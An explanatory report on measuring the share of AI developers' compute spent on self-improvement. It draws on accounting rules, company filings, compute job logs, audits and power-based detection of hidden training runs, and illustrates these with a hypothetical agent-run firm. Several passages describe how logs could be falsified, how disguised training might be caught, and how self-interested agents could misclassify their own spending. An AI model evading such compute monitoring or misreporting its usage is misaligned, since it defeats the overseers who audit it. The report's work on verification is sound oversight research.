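Most of these definitions depend on whether work is new or its outcome uncertain, whereas principals want to know whom it benefits. Suppose the railway asks for a system that can understand passengers calling from noisy platforms, and nobody has yet built a good one. Ostler spends $6 million on experiments. Meanwhile, its agents spend $12 million retraining the model that runs them, using a published method and more chips. The $6 million counts as R&D under the Frascati Manual, even though it went toward what the railway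 asked for. Most of the $12 million doesn't count, because the method is already in use, even though the work is plainly self-improvement. An outsider who used official R&D figures to measure self-improvement would include the $6 million and miss most of the $12 million.

US tax law has some rules about who pays for research and who uses the result. Section 41 excludes research that someone else funds and the adaptation of an existing product to a particular customer's needs. It also applies a stricter test to software for a company's own administration than to software that outsiders use. If a program serves both purposes and the company can't separate the parts, the company may count 25% of the research cost, provided it expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of use. Processing time is one accepted way to measure that use.

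Suppose Ostler spends $4 million on research for a model that answers passengers and also does the bookkeeping. Under the flat rate, it could count $1 million of that whether passengers accounted for 10% or 80% of the processing time. This is convenient for a tax office but useless for the pension fund. Measuring processing time would still be worthwhile, but an auditor should use the actual figures, since the tax rule relies on what the company expected when development began.

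Some ways of improving an AI-run organization fall outside all of these definitions. The simplest is to rent a better model by the month. The US regulation does not count choosing between vendors' products as experimentation, the Frascati Manual requires new knowledge, and accountants would book the rent as a running cost. If Ostler stopped its own $20 million of research and spent the money on a stronger rented model, its reported R&D would fall to zero, even though its agents might improve more than before.

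Changes in how agents work together can just as easily be left out of research spending. Skyfall AI's coordinating agent resembles the regulation's example of rearranging work stations on an assembly line, a management change that doesn't count as research. Better definitions would capture little extra spending, because such a change may cost almost nothing.

### One training run in the accounts

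Whether a company expenses or capitalizes a cost can change the reported share even when everyone agrees on which spending counts. Suppose Ostler spends $95 million a year on everything except final training runs, including $15 million on experiments. At the start of year 1 it pays $30 million for a final run, uses the model for three years, and does no other final run in that time. If it capitalizes the run, it records $10 million of the cost in each of the three years.

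| Treatment of the $30 million run | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensed as R&D | 36% | 16% | 16% |
| Capitalized, with the yearly charge counted as R&D | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Capitalized, with the yearly charge counted as a cost of serving customers | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The percentages are R&D as a share of all reported costs. Expensing matches the timing of the spending most closely, so the burst is visible when it happens. Spreading the charge hides the burst but does not change the three-year total. Putting the charge under customer service is worst for an outsider, because the run never appears as R&D.

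Capitalizing also understates spending on self-improvement when that spending is growing fast. If Ostler's training runs cost $5 million, $15 million and $45 million in successive years, and it spreads each cost over three years, the third year's charge is about $22 million, less than half of the $45 million it spent on training that year. It can overstate spending when a model becomes obsolete early. If Ostler replaced its $30 million model after one year, it would have to write off the remaining $20 million, and its year 2 accounts would include a large cost for a run that was already over.

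Recent changes in US tax law have also distorted tax figures. According to the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, US companies had to spread domestic research costs over five years and foreign ones over 15 from 2022, until Congress restored immediate deduction for domestic research from 2025. Ostler could have deducted only $3 million of a $30 million domestic training run in 2022, because the five years started at mid-year, and $6 million in each of the next two years. It could then have deducted the remaining $15 million in 2025, so its research deductions would have jumped that year even if it had trained nothing.

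An outsider can undo most of this by adding newly capitalized development costs to reported R&D and subtracting any charges for earlier years' runs. Companies that follow IAS 38 must publish the yearly additions to their intangible assets, so a rough adjustment is possible. According to KPMG, FASB considered requiring a similar yearly breakdown for capitalized software but left it out of the final rules.

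## What company filings and outside estimates show

### Anthropic's share registration

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing of October 2026. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). That puts R&D compute at roughly $4.5 billion or more in six months, and the cost of running Claude for customers at less than $3 billion.

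The customer share is an estimate because compute and infrastructure is a single expense that covers both serving customers and improving Anthropic's AI systems, and the same chips can do either. The split depends on how the estimate assigns the cost of chips that sit idle between busy periods, of answers to people on free plans, and of Anthropic staff's own use of Claude.

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* allows a rough check. If the margin in its headline means that serving customers cost 15% of first-half revenue, the cost was about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill. That is consistent with "less than a third", but both figures may rest on the same estimate, so their agreement is little added evidence. The check also doesn't address whether training is partly a cost of today's products.

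Anthropic added its third-quarter results on November 2. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in those three months, more than in the first half of the year, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The figures for the first two quarters in this table are calculated from the half-year total and the reported ratio of revenue to compute.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
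|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

These percentages cover all compute, not just compute for self-improvement, so the rise in the third quarter doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic did more research. About half of that quarter's bill, $5.0 billion, paid for short-term rentals, which cost significantly more than Anthropic's multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

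The expensive rentals also make the split between R&D and customers less certain, because Anthropic could defend more than one way of assigning their cost. Suppose short-term chips cost 50% more per hour and customers used a third of all chip-hours. If Anthropic assigned customers only short-term chips, on the grounds that it had rented them to meet demand, serving customers would make up 42% of the bill. If it assigned customers only the cheaper long-term chips, the figure would be 28%.

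Total expenses are also an unstable denominator. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If half of the compute was for R&D, that half made up 28% of operating costs, or 32% excluding those charges.

Rijo notes that these interim figures are unaudited. Auditors would test the company's records and check that it had followed accounting rules, which would make the totals more reliable, but they wouldn't judge whether an experiment made Claude more capable.

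### Anthropic in 2025: one sum, three percentages

The split of Anthropic's 2025 spending between training and serving customers comes from leaks. The research group Epoch AI assembled its figures from reports in The Information, a technology news site. By these figures, Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch assumes covers all of the company's R&D compute.

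Epoch calculated the other two figures. The Information had reported a projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, and adding revenue to that gives total expenses of $9.7 billion. The reported gross margin was 40%, so running models for customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

| Denominator | Calculation | R&D compute share |
|---|---|---|
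| Compute | $4.1bn ÷ ($4.1bn + $2.7bn) | 60% |
| All expenses | $4.1bn ÷ $9.7bn | 42% |
| Revenue | $4.1bn ÷ $4.5bn | 91% |

Anthropic's later filing allows a check of the leaked total. The two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion, the same as the cloud bill that The Information reported for the year. Anthropic's accounts show $4.381 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned about 69 cents of revenue per dollar of compute in the fourth quarter. Revenue that quarter was about $2.04 billion, so compute cost just under $3 billion, bringing the full-year total to about $7.3 billion. The leaked total was therefore only about 7% too low, and part of the gap may be infrastructure that isn't cloud compute. This comparison doesn't show how Anthropic divided the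 total, which the 60% depends on.

The three percentages can also move in different directions. Suppose R&D stayed at 60% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. It would have cost $5.4 billion in those six months, more than in all of 2025. But because sales grew so fast, its share of revenue would have fallen from 91% to 33%, and an outsider who followed only that share would think Anthropic had cut back.

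### OpenAI's leaked budget and accounts

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. The underlying figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. Epoch added training and research together because nobody outside the company knew how OpenAI separated them.

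OpenAI had spread the cost of its research compute over "multiple years". Epoch guessed two, so it doubled the $1 billion to estimate actual spending at $2 billion. If the cost was spread over three years instead, research compute would have cost $3 billion and total R&D compute $6 billion, but the R&D share of compute would rise only from 74% to 77%.

Epoch estimated how much of the $5 billion went into final training runs by adding up the cost of the run for each model that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). Middle values of about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 give roughly $390 million. All the final runs together came to about $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute spending. Because the method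 counts only released or announced models, it would include a failed full-sized run among the experiments.

OpenAI's audited accounts have also leaked. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that they show $7.81 billion in R&D spending in 2024 and $2.65 billion in cost of revenue, the direct cost of what the company sold. Epoch's $5 billion fits within the R&D total, which also covers researchers' pay, but so would $4 billion or $6 billion. The accounts therefore only rule out a much larger figure.

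For 2025, the leaked accounts are more informative because they show what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main compute supplier. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* lists $10.59 billion of these payments under R&D, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and $527 million under sales and marketing. If all of this money bought compute, R&D accounted for 62% of the compute spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's compute that year as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference.

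The gap may come from what each source counts as compute. The payments to Microsoft total $17.2 billion, more than the $16.3 billion that Epoch uses for OpenAI's entire cloud bill that year, so some of the money may have bought other things. A range of about 50% to 62% is as precise as this evidence allows. The Financial Times verified the 2025 accounts, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* still describes them as "reported, not filed". Leaks can reveal spending that a company would rather keep private, but outsiders often have to guess how the figures are defined.

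### Two Chinese prospectuses

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese AI companies, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both disclosed their spending on R&D compute, so outsiders don't have to infer it from a margin. The dollar figures below are from Epoch AI, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
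|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $38 million | $9 million |
| All expenses | $314 million | $312 million |
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |
| R&D share of compute | 79% | 95% |
| R&D compute as a share of expenses | 45% | 59% |
| R&D compute as a share of revenue | 268% | 678% |

Even the disclosed figures are incomplete or inconsistent. Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai's R&D compute figure covers only fees to outside suppliers, not hardware that Z.ai owns. For MiniMax, Epoch's breakdown gives $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the money covers twelve months, the table overstates MiniMax's shares.

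The prospectuses don't give the cost of final training runs, which Denain and Wu estimated from the number of operations each model took to train:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. A pretraining run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second costs about $1.2 million at 35% utilization and $1.50 per chip-hour, but $5.6 million at 15% and $3. Both cases lie within the ranges that Denain and Wu use, so these estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more even when the number of operations is known.

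Final runs made up an estimated 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to Z.ai's.

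### Estimates from chips and electricity

Outsiders can also estimate how many chips a company uses. Epoch's September 2026 estimates cover five AI developers and express all their chips as the equivalent number of H100s.

| Developer | Chips in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
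| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate the number of chips OpenAI uses from the power they draw. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and divides the power by what each type of chip needs. The assumed mix greatly affects the estimate because, by Epoch's figures, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s or about 480 of the newer GB200s, which together have the computing power of roughly 1,210 H100s.

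As a check, Epoch also used market rental prices to convert OpenAI's reported cloud spending into a number of chips. This gave 1.64 million chips for the end of 2025, close to the estimate based on power. For the end of 2024 it gave 506,000, about a third more than the power-based estimate of 384,000.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because the 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch has to estimate how much of each parent company's computing goes to the AI lab rather than to other work, such as choosing advertisements.

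The number of chips a company runs doesn't show what it uses them for. Epoch based its even split for OpenAI on reported spending, not electricity use. An estimate of capacity can still help check a company's claim that it has cut its research, because it puts an upper bound on the company's total computing.

The split between R&D and serving customers also depends on whose servers are counted. Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, and records all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's products that used its models, and Microsoft paid for the computing. Epoch thinks the servers Microsoft used for this may have equalled up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity. If OpenAI's own chips were evenly split between R&D and customers, adding that full quarter would lower the R&D share from 50% to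 40%.

### Chips bought, leased and promised

Anthropic has so far rented nearly all the compute in its accounts. Tully reports that its capital spending, which includes equipment it buys, was just $482 million in the first half of 2026, and that it is now starting to buy chips for some data centres. It will also lease chips under a $63 billion deal, with deliveries from 2027, according to Dina.

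Chip purchases are harder to count because a company pays for the chips years before they wear out and can change their use at any time. The sensible method is to spread the cost over the chips' life, as with a capitalized training run, and split each year's charge according to how the chips were used that year. Suppose Ostler buys $40 million of chips that last four years, a charge of $10 million a year. It uses them mostly for experiments and training at first, then gradually moves them to answering passengers.

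| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours used for self-improvement | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | |
| Self-improvement, by use | $8m | $6m | $4m | $2m | $20m |
| Self-improvement, by purpose at purchase | $40m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $40m |

Counting the purchase by its original purpose doubles the total and puts all of it in the first year. Leased chips work the same way, with the year's lease cost in place of the $10 million. If Ostler borrowed to buy its chips, the interest should count too, because the rent a cloud company charges already includes the cost of financing. Epoch's totals for company expenses omit financing costs, so a company that switched from renting to buying with borrowed money would appear to spend less on compute than it did. A total for the whole industry should not count a chip both when a cloud company buys it and when an AI company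 rents it.

Commitments to future spending should be excluded from the share spent on improving AI systems, because no one can know today whether a chip running in 2040 will train models or serve customers. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, which is 48 times its compute bill for the first nine months of the year. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before 2031, with nearly all the rest due by 2045.

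Commitments are more useful for predicting the total. The $69.8 billion is about 77% more than a year of compute would cost at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic's computing will probably keep growing quickly, although some of the money may buy equipment that lasts for years. Spending plans are weaker evidence because a company can drop them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

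Compute commitments can also raise the self-improvement share later. Tully reports that seven of Anthropic's contracts total $630 billion and that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

Suppose Ostler has agreed to pay for $80 million of compute a year, and passenger traffic halves. The compute needed to serve customers falls from $40 million to $20 million. If the agents use the spare chips for experiments, the core self-improvement share doubles from 25% to 50%, though Ostler's spending hasn't changed and the agents may have signed the contract in good faith to serve passengers. An auditor should therefore classify compute by how the agents used it rather than why they bought it, and list idle chips separately. This requires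 records of actual use, such as the July 2026 snapshot of Anthropic's internal compute.

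## Measuring use from logs of computing jobs

A log of computing jobs records how a company used the chips that its accounts show it paid for. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that developing AI on a large scale takes big clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

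### What the log contains

Dean and Larsen published the most detailed proposal for such a log on November 17, 2026. Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours (a thousand chips running for four days use 96,000). Every job would have a row listing the person or account responsible, the type of chip and the time it ran, plus details that depend on the kind of job.

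| Kind of job | Further details |
|---|---|
| R&D | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job; any jobs and agents it started in turn |
| Serving customers | Model; amount of text; the conversation, if the company keeps it; whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model; amount of text; the jobs it was monitoring |

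The example log lists a training job that used 96,000 chip-hours a few rows from a customer's request that used 0.4. The training job used as much as 240,000 such requests, so an auditor with limited time should start with the largest jobs.

The links between jobs matter most in an AI-run organization. Suppose one of Ostler's planning agents asks a coding agent to improve how the model handles station names, and the coding agent starts 30 test runs. Without the links, the planning agent's work would look like ordinary office work in the logs.

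The log also has to cover rented chips, since some developers rent most of their compute. Cloud companies' invoices could be used to check that the log is complete. Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's total compute would be a much rougher check. The top of Epoch's range for Anthropic is about twice the bottom, so only a very large omission would be noticeable.

### Adding up different chips

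A new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so Dean and Larsen convert everything into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion can change the answer a lot. Suppose Ostler rents H100s at $2 an hour for most of its work and newer GB200s at $4 an hour for experiments and final training runs. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so each GB200 hour counts as about 2.5 H100 hours.

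| Unit | Experiments and final run | All compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chip-hours | 5 million | 35 million | 14% |
| H100-equivalent hours | 12.5 million | 42.5 million | 29% |
| Money | $20 million | $80 million | 25% |

Plain chip-hours are the worst of the three measures because they count an hour on Ostler's best chips the same as an hour on its oldest. The weighted figure is better, but it depends on the weight. The 2.5 compares the chips' computing power, but the speed of generating text is often limited by memory instead, so a fair weight for serving passengers could be higher or lower. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation.

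### Sorting jobs by purpose

Next, AI models and people split the work of sorting the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. Dean and Larsen count four kinds of job as capability work: experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these.

They list idle compute separately. It includes spare chips kept ready in case others fail, chips down for repair, and new racks that haven't started work.

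An invented company illustrates the result. Capability work takes 66% of its compute when nothing limits the pace of development, and 20% under a slowdown. The 66% includes capability R&D (64%) and serving customers whose conversations are later used in training (2%). The other 34% is split among serving other customers (19%), idle chips (7%), models that check for misuse (4%), and other R&D (4%). Leaving out the idle chips would raise capability work's share from 66% to 71%. Under the slowdown, serving customers rises to 51%, so much of the freed compute goes to customers instead of sitting idle.

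These percentages are examples, not measurements, but they show how large a change a log would have to detect if governments or companies adopted such limits.

### Hard cases

*Reinforcement learning* is fairly easy to classify once the log links each job to its training run. If reinforcement learning in Ostler's final run uses 500,000 chip-hours, all of them count as capability work, even if 350,000 of them go to generating answers. If Ostler uses it only to teach a model the railway's refund rules, and nothing from that work goes into Ostler's next model, the hours count toward the railway's order.

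*Synthetic data*, meaning training examples written by a model, can change purpose after it is generated. Ostler's agents might invent 20,000 refund disputes in March to test the railway's model, then add them to the next model's training data in September. The March entry, though accurate when the agents made it, would then be wrong. An auditor therefore has to track later uses of each dataset and correct earlier reports. Data that the agents generated for training and then threw away should still count, for the same reason that failed experiments do.

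*Customer conversations* raise the same timing problem, but reusing them takes almost no extra compute. Ostler would have answered its passengers anyway, so counting the compute for those answers as self-improvement overstates how much its agents chose to use for improving themselves. Leaving it out, however, omits some of the compute that went into the next model. Dean and Larsen count it, even when a company paraphrases the conversations before training on them, but show it separately. That seems the best solution, since readers who disagree can subtract it.

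*Internal agents* are the largest source of doubt, and their share is growing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Output rose in sales and contract processing as well as in code, so the agents were doing more than research. People can't sort the work by reading it, because even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce.

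AI models therefore do most of the sorting, and people check samples. At Ostler, these could be the same models whose spending is in question, so the pension fund's auditor should bring a different model and compare the results. Some of the agents' work will remain ambiguous. For example, an agent that speeds up Ostler's internal search tool helps both the bookkeepers and the experiments.

*Safety work that also raises capability* shows the drawback of Dean and Larsen's broad definition. If Ostler trains its model to admit when it doesn't know a fare, passengers get fewer false promises and also better answers, so the definition counts the whole cost as capability spending. This keeps capability gains from going uncounted because the work is labeled as safety, but it makes a developer that does a lot of useful safety research look as though it is racing ahead on capability.

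Capability work is defined as having "any positive capabilities effects", while other R&D may have minimal ones, so a job with a tiny effect fits both definitions. Dean and Larsen reply that the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute counted as other R&D. That is reasonable for telling 66% from 20%, but much less so for an organization close to a limit.

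A smaller problem is that their "safety" category includes all internal inference without significant capability effects, so Ostler's bookkeeping would count as safety work. A separate category for running the business would avoid this.

### From chip-hours to money

A pension fund will want the result in dollars, which is each group's chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price of the chips it used. Here is Ostler's computing use for the year, after an auditor has sorted the log.

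| Jobs | Chip | Chip-hours | Cost | Capability work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering passengers | H100 | 19 million | $38 million | No |
| Answers later used for training | H100 | 1 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Tailoring the railway's model | H100 | 4 million | $8 million | No |
| Invented refund cases, reused in the next model | H100 | 1 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Agents doing bookkeeping and planning | H100 | 3.5 million | $7 million | No |
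| Agents writing code for experiments | H100 | 1.5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Experiments with no capability benefit | GB200 | 0.25 million | $1 million | No |
| All other experiments | GB200 | 3.5 million | $14 million | Yes |
| Final training run | GB200 | 1.25 million | $5 million | Yes |

Capability work comes to $26 million, or 33% of compute spending. Excluding the reused answers and refund cases, which Ostler would have paid for anyway, it comes to $22 million, or 28%. With only five broad categories, Ostler could have reported anything from 6% to 50%. The log narrows this range because it splits up both the agents' work and the tailoring. Under the broad categories, an auditor had to accept or reject each of them as a whole.

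Prices can still change the share when nothing else changes. If GB200s fell to $3 an hour, capability work's share would be 28% instead of 33% for the same jobs. An auditor comparing two years should price both at the same rates and also report what Ostler actually paid.

### Publishing and auditing the result

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the split every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category. The company would choose these at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

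A sample of that size is likely to reveal large mistakes. If 10% of the compute in that category belongs in the other one, a sample of 30 projects has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, chance of revealing the error. If only 1% does, the chance is 26% for one report and 98% over six months of reports. These chances hold only if a reader can recognize a misplaced project from its description.

Developers would initially include the disclosure in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Dean and Larsen want it to move as soon as possible into financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect this would also lead chief executives and boards to check their own companies more carefully.

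Companies can falsify logs, and Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They think additional auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the true share for a company reporting 20% could be anywhere from 14% to 26%, which is easy to distinguish from 66%. At Ostler, however, 6% of compute costs $4.8 million, nearly as much as a final training run. The 6% is also a forecast, since no company has yet gone through such an audit.

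### Anthropic's July snapshot

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, gives one of the few real figures of this kind. It estimates that safety research took about 6% of AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20.

IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the estimate leaves out research that improves both safety and capability, and the compute that runs safety classifiers. Like Dean and Larsen, Anthropic does not count mixed work as safety research. It also points out that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so 6% of compute does not mean 6% of the company's research effort.

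Press reports disagree about what a further figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 takes it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. The second reading is probably right, because it fits a measure of how compute divides between safety and other research, and IT之家's account is more detailed. If so, safety's share of compute was about twice as high in AI-driven research as in R&D overall, but the figure can't be used to work out how much compute AI-driven research used.

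The snapshot covers only R&D compute, not the compute that serves customers, so it doesn't give a self-improvement share either. If R&D took 60% of Anthropic's compute that week, safety research was a little under 4% of the total and other R&D was about 56%. If R&D took 70%, other R&D was about 66%. These are upper estimates of the self-improvement share, because some of the other R&D may not have improved any model. At Dean and Larsen's invented company, non-capability work takes 4 of the 68 points for R&D, or about 6%, which is similar to safety research's share of R&D in the snapshot.

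A single week of logs can be unrepresentative of the year. Suppose Ostler does its $5 million final run over five weeks and spreads the rest of its computing evenly over the year. Experiments and the final run together would take 53% of its compute in a week during the run, 20% in any other week, and 25% over the whole year. Reports every two weeks would avoid this problem if together they covered the whole year.

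Outsiders are beginning to get access to the underlying records. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has started working with evaluators embedded in the company. But the public can't always judge the evidence that evaluators see. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

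### Checking the chips from outside

An auditor can also compare a log with physical evidence from the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting, intended for countries that have agreed not to do large training runs. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The data centre then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

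The smaller the forbidden job, the more computing hours an inspector has to verify to rule it out. Ostler's GB200s work 5 million hours a year, and its final run takes 1.25 million. The inspector would have to verify more than 75% of the hours to rule out a second run of that size on those chips, and more than 99% to rule out an unreported experiment of 50,000 hours. The method is therefore much better suited to enforcing a ban on giant training runs than to measuring the self-improvement share, because most R&D compute goes to experiments.

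One way to verify an entry is to repeat part of the job and compare the results. Since the code and data are secret, this requires a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. Alternatively, inspectors could restrict what the chips can do by allowing groups of, say, 128 to exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would carry the text of customers' questions and answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train one model together.

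Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could classify jobs from power use alone, but thought it might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Recent experiments are more encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. A detection program learned the pattern of permitted activity (reading prompts, generating answers and idling) and flagged any five-second stretch that looked different, so it needed no examples of AI training jobs.

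The program flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. In a continuous test it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson also cites two other 2026 studies that used labelled examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp's program reached 97% accuracy from a chip's electric current on types of model that were not among its examples, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% from chips' own sensors across nine types of chip.

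These results are strong, but Kimpson tested only one chip, running a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for almost all of the chip's idle time.

False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. The rate of one in 8.8 hours is rough because it is based on a single alarm, but over Ostler's 35 million chip-hours it would mean about 4 million false alarms a year, or 11,000 a day. An inspector would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm.

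A detector of training is most useful for checking individual rows of the log. If a row records a rack of chips as answering passengers all week but the rack's electric current indicates training, the auditor knows which job to ask about. Even a perfect detector would not measure self-improvement, because it would flag the $8 million of tailoring that the railway ordered and miss the $7 million that Ostler spent on reused answers, invented refund cases and agents writing code for experiments, which was all inference.

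Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the technical methods they surveyed needed years of further work. They thought physical inspections could often replace these methods, and that staff interviews and whistleblower protections were likely to be effective. An AI-run organization with only a few human lawyers has hardly anyone to interview, so its auditors would rely more on the log and the chips.

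## Dividing costs that serve customers and future models alike

Even a complete log can't show how to divide the cost of a job that serves two purposes. Suppose Ostler's $10 million of tailoring is one training run. The resulting model answers the railway's passengers this year, and Ostler will also use it as the starting point for next year's model. The log shows which chips Ostler used and for how long, but not how much of the $10 million belongs to each purpose, because much of the computation served both.

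Some economists have concluded that no division of a joint cost is justifiable. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) notes that organizations usually have to divide such costs anyway, and looks for principles that at least rule out unfair divisions.

### A ceiling and a floor

In their example, three towns could share a water system for $10.6 million a year or build separate ones for $12.2 million. Dividing the shared cost by population would charge the largest town about $7.1 million, but it could supply itself for $6.5 million, so it would have good reason to refuse. A user should therefore pay no more than its *stand-alone cost*, the cost of serving that user separately.

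The floor is the *incremental cost*, the amount a user adds to the total when everyone else is already included. Serving only the other two towns would cost $8.0 million, so the middle-sized town adds $2.6 million. If it paid less, the others would be subsidizing it.

To apply these ideas, Ostler needs to estimate what a separate run for each purpose would have cost. Suppose a run for the railway alone would have cost $8 million, and a run for only the next model $6 million. Together they would have cost $14 million, $4 million more than the shared run, because they would have repeated $4 million of work. The next model's stand-alone cost is $6 million. Its incremental cost is $2 million, which is the $10 million Ostler paid minus the $8 million for the railway alone.

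Young and colleagues show that the ceiling and the floor are two versions of the same test. The full $10 million must be divided between the railway's product and the next model, so if the product bears no more than its stand-alone cost of $8 million, the next model must bear at least $2 million.

### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives one point between these limits. It charges each use the cost that use adds when it joins the project, averaged over every order in which the uses could join. If the next model joins first, it adds $6 million and the railway's product adds $4 million. If the next model joins second, it adds $2 million and the railway's product adds $8 million. The averages are $4 million for the next model and $6 million for the railway's product.

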